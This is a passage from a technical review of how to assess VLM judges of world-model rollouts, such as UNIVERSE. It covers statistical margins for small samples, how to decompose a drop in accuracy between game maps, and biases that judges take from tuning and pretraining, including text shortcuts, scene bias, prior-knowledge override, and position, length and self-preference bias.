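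Character recognition has a similar gap. The judge sees eight frames from a short segment of a ten-second rollout. If the world model turned one character into another before that segment, the judge is correct to name the new character, even though the rollout has failed. To catch this, the user must compare the judge's answer with the character shown at the start of the rollout.

### A study with blind labels

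In a stronger study, people would label the clips without seeing the judge's answers. Two raters who had no part in building the judge would each label every clip with one of the eight actions, "something else" or "can't tell". They would do the same for the 13 characters. Researchers could then compare the judge with each rater and the raters with each other. If the raters chose the same action for 80% of clips and the judge matched each rater on 78%, the judge would agree with people about as often as they agree with each other.

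Li et al. (2025), in *WorldModelBench*, come closer to this design. They collected human labels of violations in generated videos, such as breaches of physical laws, and fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter judge on those labels. They scored the judge by its error in predicting violations, which was 9.9% lower than GPT-4o's.

For UNIVERSE, blind labels would also have taken less work. All three question formats ask about the same action or character, so one action label and one character label per clip would be enough to score all six answers. Each rater would have supplied 480 labels for the 240 clips instead of 1,440 ratings. Researchers could also use these labels to test other judges and to check whether each clip matched its command, whereas the existing ratings apply only to the answers UNIVERSE gave.

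A smaller experiment could measure the raters' leniency directly by replacing some of UNIVERSE's answers with wrong ones, without telling the raters which, and counting how many of the wrong ones the raters accept on each map. The wrong answers would have to be plausible, such as "jumping up" for a level jump, because a rater who rejects an absurd answer might still accept a near miss.

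## How should an accuracy gap between environments be read?

UNIVERSE's graded accuracy on yes-or-no action questions was 98% on Skygarden and 68% on map G. The judge may be less skilled on map G because it never trained on that map, but the gap could also have other causes. With only 30 clips per map, the map G clips may be harder by chance. The correct answer may be "yes" more often on one map than on the other. The map G clips may also show less of what the judge needs, or people may have rated the judge's answers less reliably there. Each explanation needs a separate check, and the published figures are enough for some of these checks.

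### How large a gap chance can produce

Hendriksen and colleagues justify their sample size with the usual formula for a 95% margin of error, 1.96σ/√n, where n is the number of rollouts and σ is the standard deviation of their scores. They assume σ is about 0.2, which gives a margin of 7 points for 30 rollouts, and call this precise enough for comparisons.

For answers that are either right or wrong, σ = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, so a σ of 0.2 corresponds to an accuracy of about 96%. UNIVERSE's mean action accuracy on map G is 66%, which gives a σ of 0.47 and a margin of 17 points for one question per rollout. The assumed σ of 0.2 might suit an average over all six questions about a rollout, but the study reports results for action and character questions separately.

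The judge answered three action questions about each clip, so its mean action accuracy on a map comes from 90 answers. If those answers were independent, the margin would shrink to 10 points. But a clip that is hard to read will probably cause errors on all three. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such groups of related questions. When every group has m questions and any two answers in a group have correlation ρ, the standard error for n answers is roughly

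$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)}.$$

With 90 answers in groups of three, the margin is 10 points if ρ is 0, 14 if it is 0.5, and 17 if it is 1, when the extra questions in each group add no information. The true margin must be below 17, because the three formats have different accuracies and so their answers can't match perfectly. Clustering matters more when groups are larger. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that does this kind of analysis from a table of individual answers.

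The next table applies these formulas to the difference between Skygarden and the unseen maps. Its margins are slightly too wide because they don't account for half credit for partly correct answers.

| Comparison with Skygarden | Difference in points | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Action, mean of six maps | −1.5 | 10 to 17 |
| Action, binary, mean of six maps | −13.9 | 7 |
| Action, multiple-choice, mean of six maps | +6.7 | 19 |
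| Action, open-ended, mean of six maps | +2.8 | 17 |
| Character, mean of six maps | +5.5 | 6 to 11 |
| Action, binary, map G only | −30.0 | 17 |

The 1.5-point drop in mean action accuracy is far too small to distinguish from chance. Even with the narrower margin, the data are consistent with anything from a ten-point loss to an eight-point gain. UNIVERSE may therefore have lost accuracy on actions, though any average loss on these maps was probably not very large. The two drops on binary questions, by contrast, exceed their margins.

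These formulas assume that the sample is large enough for the average to follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this assumption often fails with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The failure is most obvious when a judge gets every question right, because the formula then gives a margin of error of zero. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which still gives reasonable results near 0% and 100%. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. UNIVERSE's perfect character scores on some maps are therefore consistent with a true error rate of about one in nine.

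A similar method for differences gives a range of 11 to 48 points for map G's drop in binary accuracy, which counts partly correct answers as wrong. The drop still looks real, but its size is very uncertain.

Bowyer and colleagues found that, for small samples of clustered data, Miller's clustered formula also gave intervals that were too narrow, while a Bayesian model of the clusters did not. With only 30 clips per map, the Bayesian model is safer.

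Miller also gives a formula for the sample size needed to detect a difference. Applied to two separate sets of clips with one question each, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where n is the number of clips per map. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a drop from 75% to 65% takes about 330 clips per map, and detecting one from 75% to 70% takes about 1,250. With 30 clips, a judge that scored 75% on the familiar map would have to lose about 34 points before the study could reliably detect the loss.

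### Many comparisons and only six maps

Map G stands out partly because it had the lowest binary score of six unseen maps. Comparing six maps with Skygarden on six kinds of question gives 36 comparisons. If accuracy were the same on every map, about two of these would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

If UNIVERSE were equally accurate on both maps, a gap in binary scores as large as the one between Skygarden and map G would occur about 0.6% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons multiplies this probability by the number of comparisons, which gives 3% for six maps and 20% for all 36 comparisons. Only the 3% is fairly strong evidence of a difference in accuracy. Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, as Bowyer and colleagues note, so the true figures are somewhat lower.

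A better approach is to test once for each kind of question whether accuracy varied among the seven maps at all. For binary action questions, chance alone would produce so much variation only about 0.02% of the time, according to a chi-squared test. This result remains convincing after correcting for testing six kinds of question. For multiple-choice and open-ended action questions, the probabilities are 20% and 13%. Scores on multiple-choice questions ranged from 43% to 77%, but that spread isn't surprising with 30 clips per map.

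The fact that some maps were unseen can't fully explain the lower accuracy on the binary questions, because UNIVERSE scored between 93% and 97% on maps B, C and D, which were also absent from its tuning data. The losses were on maps E, F and G. The 30-point gap on map G is probably an overestimate, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low partly by chance.

The drop in accuracy is less certain for maps in general than for these six. The average binary score on the six maps was 14 points below Skygarden's, with a margin of error of about seven points. That margin accounts for the choice of clips but not the choice of maps. If the six are treated as a random sample of possible maps, the margin grows to about 14 points, as large as the drop. More clips from the same maps would barely reduce it, because most of it comes from differences between maps.

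*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) treats the four broad domains of MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, as fixed, because four are too few to estimate how domains vary in general. The same choice is reasonable for six maps, as long as the conclusions apply only to those maps.

### A different mix of answers

A judge's accuracy can differ between two environments even if it judges each type of movement equally well in both. Suppose it is right about 95% of jumps and 60% of sidesteps everywhere. On a map where 80% of clips show jumps and the rest show sidesteps, its accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. On a flat map where only 30% show jumps, its accuracy is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5%. The 17.5-point gap comes entirely from the different proportions of jumps and sidesteps.

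To remove this effect, researchers can calculate accuracy separately for each correct answer and average the results with the same weights in every environment. If jumps and sidesteps get equal weight, the judge scores 77.5% on both maps. The equally weighted average is called balanced accuracy, and it works with any number of answers. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On a set in which 8.3% of the responses broke a rule, one judge had higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but the other had higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%) because it caught more of the violations.

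Reweighting makes scores from small samples less precise. If the first map has 30 clips and only six show sidesteps, those six determine half the reweighted score, and the margin of error grows from about 11 points to 20. With eight actions and 30 clips, some actions might not appear on a map at all, and reweighting can't correct for that. Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing clips so that every map has the same number of each action.

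Hendriksen and colleagues don't report the mix of actions on each map, so nobody can reweight the published scores. They also don't report how many yes-or-no questions had "no" as the right answer, but a bias towards "yes" in UNIVERSE probably can't explain its whole drop on map G. On Skygarden, only one of its answers was not fully correct. If ten of the 30 questions there had "no" as the right answer, UNIVERSE got at least nine of those ten fully correct. At that rate, it would make about three mistakes on map G even if every right answer there were "no", but ten of its answers there were not fully correct. A difference in the share of "no" questions could explain the drop on its own only if Skygarden had very few of them.

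The accuracy gap also depends on how question formats are weighted. UNIVERSE's mean action accuracy weights the three formats equally, and it drops by 1.5 points on unseen maps. If the formats were weighted as in its training data, where 80% of questions were open-ended, accuracy would instead rise from 77.3% to 77.8%.

### Splitting a drop into parts

Usually the mix changes and the judge also does worse on the same kind of clip. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to separate the two effects. Let P be the familiar environment, Q the new one, and Z some property of a clip, such as the action it shows. Let a_P(z) and a_Q(z) be the judge's accuracy in each environment on clips with property z. The method compares these accuracies on a shared mix S, which gives most weight to kinds of clips that are common in both environments:

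$$s(z) \propto \frac{p(z)\,q(z)}{p(z) + q(z)}.$$

Here p(z) and q(z) are the shares of clips with property z in the two environments. Cai and colleagues write the split in terms of loss. In terms of accuracy, it is

$$A_P - A_Q = \underbrace{E_P[a_P] - E_S[a_P]}_{\text{familiar mix to shared mix}} + \underbrace{E_S[a_P - a_Q]}_{\text{same mix, new environment}} + \underbrace{E_S[a_Q] - E_Q[a_Q]}_{\text{shared mix to new mix}}.$$

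Suppose the judge in the previous example is also five points less accurate on each action on the flat map, so it is right about 90% of jumps and 55% of sidesteps there. Its overall accuracy falls from 88% to 65.5%, a drop of 22.5 points. The shared mix has about 58% jumps and 42% sidesteps. Moving from the familiar mix to the shared one lowers accuracy from 88% to 80.4%. Then using the judge's accuracies on the flat map lowers it to 75.4%, and moving to the flat map's own mix lowers it to 65.5%. The change in mix therefore accounts for 17.5 points of the drop (7.6 + 9.9), and the judge's lower accuracy on the same actions accounts for the other five.

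When Z has many possible values, researchers can estimate the shared mix with a classifier that predicts which environment each clip came from. They give a clip more weight when the prediction is less certain, and very little when the clip could only have come from one environment.

Each part of the drop suggests a different remedy. Cai and colleagues showed this with models that use census data to predict whether someone has a job. A model trained on people in West Virginia was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. Most of the loss was in the middle term, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. The model lacked data on education, and adding that data raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

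In another test, the training data included only people aged 25 or under, and most of the drop in accuracy came from the change in the mix of people. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were overrepresented in the training data but not the only group, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

For video, Z is hard to choose. If Z were the whole image, a classifier could tell a garden from snow in every clip, and the two environments would have almost no comparable clips. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) suggests using either a short numerical summary of each image or interpretable features. For game clips, the features might include the action, the size of the character in the frame and how much of its body is visible.

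The result also depends on what Z leaves out. If Z includes only the action, the middle term combines a real loss of skill with the effects of worse visibility and less reliable ratings. Adding visibility to Z would move some of the middle term into the other two, just as education explained part of the difference between the two states. The middle term is therefore the part of the gap that the properties in Z don't explain.

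An average can also hide a large loss on a few kinds of clips. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method to search for such groups of clips. The user must decide in advance how large a group and its loss must be to matter, which limits the temptation to report whichever small group looks worst. The method could show whether UNIVERSE's problem on map G involved jumps or sidesteps, but 30 clips are too few for a useful search.

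### When people's ratings are less reliable

UNIVERSE's raters disagreed more on map G than on Skygarden, but random rating mistakes were probably too rare to explain the 30-point drop. Researchers can often rule out this explanation before evaluating the judge, by checking how closely the raters agree. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) did this for two LLM judges of written answers. Its nine human raters' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, and no pair fell below 0.939. Rater inconsistency would be unlikely to explain a large disagreement between a judge and this group. To compare environments, researchers would need to repeat this check in each one.

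Unreliable human ratings can also hide a judge's weakness. *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that when two people label an item differently, even a random third label will match one of them or neither, so it can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. A poor judge can therefore seem as good as a person on such items. The paper found that the gap between LLM judges and people became clearer on items where people agreed.

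To check whether disagreement among raters explains the gap, one can group clips by how strongly raters agree and compare environments within each group. If the judge scores 95% on undisputed clips from both maps, the overall gap must come from the disputed clips. If it scores 95% on undisputed clips from Skygarden but 70% on those from map G, disagreement among raters isn't the cause.

Matching clips on a noisy human measure can itself create an accuracy gap. ImageNet-v2, a new version of a well-known image recognition test, was meant to have pictures as clear as the originals. Its pictures were selected partly by how often people had accepted the label for each one. But with only a few people per picture, some scored well by luck and were less clear than they seemed. Image classifiers did 11.7 points worse on the new test. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom,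 Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured again and corrected for this bias, which left only 3.6 points of the drop unexplained. The same could happen if someone used a few noisy ratings to pick clips from map G that seemed as clear as those from Skygarden.

### Baselines for each environment

The easiest baseline to calculate is the score from always giving the most common answer. Suppose a judge names the right action in 75% of clips on each of two maps. If the most common action makes up 35% of clips on the first map and 70% on the second, the judge beats this baseline by 40 percentage points on the first and five on the second. Hendriksen and colleagues give only one such baseline for each task, with no separate figures for the seven maps in the human study.

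A human baseline shows whether the clips contain enough evidence. The person should see exactly what the judge sees, which for UNIVERSE is eight frames reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. Other people can establish the right answer from the full clip at its original resolution. If the person's accuracy also falls by 20 points on the new map, much of the judge's loss probably comes from clips that are hard for anyone to read. If the person's accuracy stays the same, the evidence is visible and the judge isn't using it. The raters in the UNIVERSE study can't serve as this baseline, because they marked the judge's answers instead of giving their own.

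Comparing a tuned judge with its untuned base model on the same frames and questions shows how much of a drop is specific to the tuned judge. RoboJev's balanced accuracy fell by 17.0 points from the familiar robot to the unseen labs, while its base model's fell by 8.7. The 8.3-point difference, about half the drop, is the advantage from tuning that didn't carry over to the unseen labs. Comparing two models on the same clips is also more precise than comparing one model on two sets of clips. By Miller's formula, if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them clip by clip halves the variance of the difference.

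A base model's scores can help show whether one map is harder than another only if the model can do the task to some extent. PaliGemma 2 scored close to zero when it had to name characters and near chance on yes-or-no questions, even on clear recordings. It could hardly do worse on a harder map, so similar low scores on two maps wouldn't show that they were equally hard. A stronger untuned VLM would be a better guide to difficulty. Hendriksen and colleagues tested untuned models only on real Skygarden footage, so there is no such comparison for the unseen maps, with either PaliGemma 2 or a stronger model.

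The most direct test for a real loss of skill is to tune a second judge on the new map and give both judges the same clips from both maps. Suppose the judge tuned on Skygarden scores 90% there and 75% on map G. If the second judge, tuned on map G, scores 77% on that map, map G is harder, and training on it recovers only two of the 15 points. If the second judge scores 88%, most of the loss comes from training on the wrong map. In that case, the second judge should also do worse than the first on Skygarden. Otherwise, it may be the better judge on every map.

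## Which biases do judges take from tuning data and pretraining?

A judge can also lose accuracy on a new map because it learned to rely on something other than the event. Suppose most jumps in its tuning clips happen beside a ledge. If the judge answers "jumping" whenever it sees a ledge, it will do well on those clips and badly on a map where characters mostly walk past ledges. Biases like this can come from the tuning data or from the base model's pretraining. Testing the judge on more clips from the familiar environment may not reveal them, because they usually lead to the right answer there.

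### The mix of questions in UNIVERSE's training

Hendriksen and colleagues trained versions of UNIVERSE with different shares of binary, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In the versions below, 80% of the questions were about actions. The first three columns show each format's share of the training questions, and the others show accuracy in percent on real Skygarden gameplay after one pass through the training data.

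| Binary share | Multiple-choice share | Open-ended share | Action, binary | Action, multiple-choice | Action, open-ended | Character, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 92.3 | 84.3 | 31.6 | 86.4 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 90.8 | 86.6 | 32.1 | 77.6 |
| 0% | 40% | 60% | 50.0 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 50.4 |
| 0% | 20% | 80% | 50.1 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 50.5 |
| 15% | 5% | 80% | 88.9 | 81.9 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
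| 5% | 15% | 80% | 85.7 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 50.9 |

The two versions without binary training scored about 50% on binary questions, no better than guessing. They could still recognise the actions, since they named the right one in about 86% of clips when asked an open-ended question. Training for four passes instead of one left their binary accuracy near 50%.

Open-ended accuracy on actions jumped from 32% to more than 85% when the share of open-ended questions in the tuning mix grew from 40% to 60%. Always naming the most common action would score 35.5%, which is better than the 32%. The same step also removed binary questions, but that can't explain the jump, because the last two versions of the mix include them and still reach 87%.

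The number of examples alone doesn't explain these results. In the first version, open-ended action questions made up 32% of the training set, but the judge got only 34% of them right after four passes. In the fifth version, multiple-choice action questions made up 4% of the training set, and the judge got 82% of them right after one pass. The formats evidently affect one another during training, though the study doesn't explain how.

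A question type's share of the training set can matter even when it is small. Binary questions about characters made up 3% of the training set in the fifth version, and accuracy on them reached 94% after four passes. In the sixth version they made up 1%, and accuracy reached only 72%.

All these figures come from Skygarden, so they don't directly show how the mix affects accuracy elsewhere. Multiple-choice questions had the smallest share in UNIVERSE's final mix, and on clips generated by WHAM-1.6B they had the lowest action accuracy of the three formats on all seven maps. The small share may be the cause, which researchers could check by training a version with more multiple-choice questions and testing it on the same clips.

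The mix of correct answers can bias a judge too, as with robot recordings that show mostly successes.

### Shortcuts in the text

A judge doesn't need the video if the wording of the question or answer gives the verdict away. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured this in reward models that score written answers to questions about images. They started from InternVL2-8B, an open VLM, and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score, r. Each training example has an image v, a question q, a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻. The loss is

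$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(v, q, a^{+}) - r(v, q, a^{-})\bigr),$$

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's.

Three models, each trained on a different dataset, were tested on all three datasets. On average, they picked the preferred answer for 91.4% of new examples from their own dataset and 68.1% of examples from the other two. The model trained on the POVID dataset scored 100% on POVID's own test, but its lowest score on the other datasets was 47.8%, slightly below chance.

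They then trained and tested the models without images. Accuracy on the models' own datasets fell by an average of only 1.2 points. When the models had images in training but not in testing, accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The text alone was therefore enough to identify the preferred answer in most cases.

POVID shows how this can happen. Its rejected answers are good answers with false details added, and the additions often have nothing to do with the question. A model can therefore learn to reject answers with irrelevant descriptions without checking the image. Models can also use length as a clue. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs but in 67.8% of the pairs in RLHF-V, another of the datasets, so a habit of choosing short answers would help on POVID and hurt on RLHF-V. Text-only models remained accurate on their own datasets after the researchers balanced length,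 so there were other clues as well.

To see how much the ordinary models relied on such clues, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model got the example right. The model with images was much less accurate on the examples that the text-only model got wrong, by 39.5 points on average and by 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of training and test data. Some of this gap would probably appear even without a shared shortcut, since both models should struggle with ambiguous or mislabelled examples.

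Their remedy trains a text-only model next to the main one and gives each example the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t},$$

where 𝓛 is the main model's loss on the example and 𝓛ₜ is the text-only model's. Suppose the text-only model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.95 and the main model gives it 0.90. The losses are 0.05 and 0.11, so the weight is about 0.33. If the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.60 instead, the losses are 1.61 and 0.51, and the weight is 0.76. The main model therefore learns most from examples that the text alone doesn't settle. After training, the developers discard the text-only model, so using the judge costs no more than before.

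Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also made the reward models more useful for choosing among answers. Without selection, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, a general test of VLMs. When the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V chose one of 64 answers to each question, the score dropped to 39.9. With the reweighted model, the score was 44.5.

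This study switched between datasets with different methods of producing and labelling answers, not between visual environments, but a rollout judge could use the same kind of shortcut. In UNIVERSE's binary questions, for example, the most common action makes up 35.5% of the clips. If the program drew each wrong action evenly from the other seven, that action would appear in 35.5% of the questions whose answer is "yes" but only about 9% of those whose answer is "no". A judge could then be right about 63% of the time without seeing the video, by answering "yes" to every question about the most common action and "no" to all the others.

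UNIVERSE scored 93% on these questions, so it must use the video for many of them. Some of its remaining errors could come from this bias, which would lower accuracy more on a map where the action is rare. Running UNIVERSE on blank frames would show how accurately it can answer from the questions alone, but Hendriksen and colleagues report no such test.

### Guessing the action from the scene or a single frame

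Models can also learn shortcuts from visual data. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses "static bias" for a model's reliance on still features, such as the background or nearby objects, to recognise an action. The bias arises because certain actions and scenes tend to occur together in training videos, so a model can learn to recognise the scene, which any frame shows, instead of the movement.

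*MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested existing video models on videos in which the scene and the action don't match. Shown an empty snow-covered mountain, the models described a person skiing or snowboarding. They also made the reverse error, identifying a library as a boxing ring when people boxed in it. These are direct tests of a change of scene, although the models were general video models, not judges.

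*MoHallBench* (2026) chooses its misleading scenes by measuring how strongly each scene suggests an action. It uses pointwise mutual information, which in its usual form is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a, s) = \log \frac{p(a \mid s)}{p(a)},$$

where p(a) is how often action a occurs overall and p(a | s) is how often it occurs in scene s. If 10% of all clips show jumping but 40% of the clips near a ledge do, the PMI is ln 4, or about 1.4. A positive value marks a scene that could tempt a model to report the action when nobody performs it. The same calculation on UNIVERSE's tuning clips would show which parts of Skygarden predict particular actions, and so which errors to look for on other maps.

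Movement is a useful cue for UNIVERSE, whose accuracy on multiple-choice action questions rose from 61% with one frame to 91% with eight in its developers' tests. But even with one frame, it scored far higher than it would have by always naming the most common action, and the tests don't show which visual cues explain the difference. That advantage should carry over to other maps if it comes from the character's pose or the hoverboard, but it may not if it comes from Skygarden's ledges.

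Popular video tests often can't detect this problem. On MMWorld, one of the benchmarks that *Video-Index* (2026) examines, a model scored 67% with one frame and 68% with 32. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) shuffled the frames of videos from common benchmarks, and the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly changed. Such results depend on the questions as much as on the models, because even a model that understood movement perfectly would score the same with fewer or shuffled frames if one frame held the answer.

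Some models can use the order of events when a test requires it. GPT-5 answered 77.3% of the questions correctly on *TimeBlind* (2026), a benchmark built to prevent these shortcuts. It scored 52.2% with a single frame, 49.6% with shuffled frames and 47.3% with no video, while guessing would give 50%. A judge's score on an ordinary video benchmark may therefore be little help to a developer who needs to know whether it follows movement, but a harder benchmark can test this.

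### Familiar knowledge that overrides the image

Hendriksen and colleagues name biases inherited from pretraining as a risk, but they don't measure any. The risk is plausible for UNIVERSE in particular, because tuning left its pretrained vision encoder and language decoder unchanged.

One such bias is a tendency to report what is usually true instead of what the image shows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five leading VLMs to count the parts. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Across the counting questions and other tests with altered pictures or optical illusions, they averaged 17% accuracy, and about 76% of their answers matched the familiar fact or expected pattern.

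A simple classifier trained on the output of VLMs' vision encoders counted legs with 95% accuracy, which suggests that the encoders capture the needed information and the error arises later, when the language model produces the answer. Vo and colleagues also found that removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points to 38% and reduced the share of answers matching prior knowledge to 35%. Asking the models to check their answers or rely only on the image made little difference.

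Newer models still have this bias. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, mostly with small counts so that counting would be easy. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The bias doesn't show up on ordinary images, because the usual count is correct there.

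The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with a part removed and 22% to 36% of images with a part added.

These studies used still images and didn't test judges of rollouts, so their relevance to world models is an inference. The inference is strong because a world model's failures often break the rules that make prior knowledge useful. A judge that assumes an orange still exists a second after a robot picks it up will be right about real recordings, but may overlook an orange that vanishes from a generated clip. If the results for missing parts carry over, judges will overlook vanished objects more often than objects that appear from nowhere.

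A warning in the prompt is unlikely to fix this bias. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what was visible. Accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points. The robot-training system World-Gymnast gives its judge a similar warning about artifacts in generated frames, and the gain may be as small.

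### A preference for detailed answers

Judges that compare two written answers about an image or clip can favour the more detailed answer even when the detail is wrong. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, call this informativeness bias. In one of their examples, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer states that the image doesn't show the name, and the other gives a name and claims it is written on a bench. The judge chose the second, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly replied that it couldn't tell.

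Removing the image from the judges' input lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human preferences on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark only from 66.5% to 65.5%. Across six judges and two benchmarks, the largest loss was four points, and on one benchmark two judges did slightly better without the image.

GPT-4o, again without the image, then picked the more informative answer in each pair. When people had preferred the more informative answer, GPT-4o as a judge agreed with them 85.3% of the time. When people had preferred the less informative one, it agreed only 26.3% of the time. The difference, 59 percentage points, is the measure of the bias, and for three other judges it was between 41 and 60 points. Pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer may also be harder to judge for other reasons, so the bias might explain only part of the difference.

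Longer answers are usually more detailed, but length explains only part of the effect. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the bias on the same benchmark was still 34 to 45 points for the four judges.

This bias makes accuracy depend on how often the more detailed answer is wrong. In the original benchmark, people preferred the less informative answer in 32% of pairs, and GPT-4o scored 66%. Its accuracy on each kind of pair implies an overall score of 56% if the two kinds were equally common, and 38% if people preferred the less informative answer in 80% of pairs. The researchers confirmed the decline by resampling their data to change this mix, but they did not test a new visual environment. A new environment could also change the mix, for instance if the model writing the descriptions invents more details about places it doesn't know.

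A correction called BIRCH has the judge use the image to fix the errors in both answers and merge the results into one reference. The judge then compares the original answers with that reference. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8%. On pairs with a misleading detailed answer, its agreement rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing. BIRCH roughly doubled the time per judgment for one open model.

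UNIVERSE is less exposed to this bias because it answers a question with a short label instead of choosing between two descriptions.

### Position, length and self-preference

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on answers written to help blind and partially sighted people. The answers are about videos of outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands handling objects. Each test pairs a reference answer with another answer, and the judge sees the pair in both orders. A judge that follows the content should pick the same answer both times, so one that picks whichever answer comes second both times is following position.

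In the position test, the other answer was the reference with an error added. In the length test, it was the reference with 114 to 138 characters of redundant text added. In the self-preference test, it was the judge's own answer to the question. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge made the same kind of choice in both orders.

| Judge | Correct answer (position test) | First answer (position test) | Second answer (position test) | Longer answer (length test) | Own answer (self-preference test) |
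|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 10.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 94.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.2 | 7.2 | 18.1 | 4.1 | 73.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34.9 | 14.9 | 20.6 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 34.8 | 17.4 | 13.2 | 80.3 | 70.7 |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 32.0 | 21.3 | 19.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.5 | 2.3 | 50.5 | 30.2 | 87.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 22.7 | 11.1 | 51.6 | 19.2 | 14.8 |

Position bias can make a judge look better or worse depending on the order of the answers. Qwen3-VL-8B would be right on about 78% of these pairs (27.5 + 50.5) if the correct answer always came second, but only about 30% if it always came first. Testing each pair in both orders reveals the bias but doesn't make the judge better at finding errors.

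A related bias is that a model may favour a multiple-choice option because of its place in the list. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) tests for this by shuffling the options and relabelling them with numbers. Hendriksen and colleagues don't report shuffling UNIVERSE's options, so it is unclear whether this bias contributed to its low multiple-choice scores on generated clips.

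The judges have different biases. The two large commercial models rarely chose padded answers, while three of the smaller open models chose them in more than half of the pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL-A3B often chose the second answer regardless of its content. A correction that helps one judge, such as equalising answer length, may therefore do little for another.

Zhao and colleagues highlight that GPT-5.4 was both the most accurate judge and the one that most often preferred its own answers, choosing them in 94.2% of pairs. That figure is hard to interpret because the test treats the reference answer as better, while a strong model may sometimes write a better answer than the reference and be right to choose it. Kimi-VL-A3B, the least accurate judge in the study, chose its own answer in only 14.8% of pairs, perhaps because its answers were worse. Quality can't easily explain why Qwen3-VL-8B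 chose its own answer in 87.8% of pairs, since that model was also weak at finding errors. A better test would have people or several other judges compare the same pairs, then measure how much more often GPT-5.4 chose its own answers than they chose GPT-5.4's.

VIABLE's judges were general models, and the table averages over all three kinds of video, so it doesn't show whether these biases grow in an unfamiliar environment. A judge's preference for its own text also doesn't show that it will favour video from a related generator. The closest evidence for video is a weak sign in IsoVRBench that VideoReward favours generators from its training data.

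Tuned judges could also inherit these biases from the models that helped produce their training data. WorldReward trained its judge partly on the verdicts of larger VLMs, and RoboReward used GPT-5 mini to plan and check artificial failures. Any consistent error in those models' verdicts becomes a "correct" answer in the training data. Agreement with the larger model would then be a poor test of the tuned judge, because both could make the same mistake.

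### Pooling unreliable judges

If each judge has its own biases, combining several might cancel them out. This works when the judges are good and make their mistakes independently. Three such judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach the right verdict by majority vote about 90% of the time. But if one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right about 79% of the time, which is worse than using the best judge alone.

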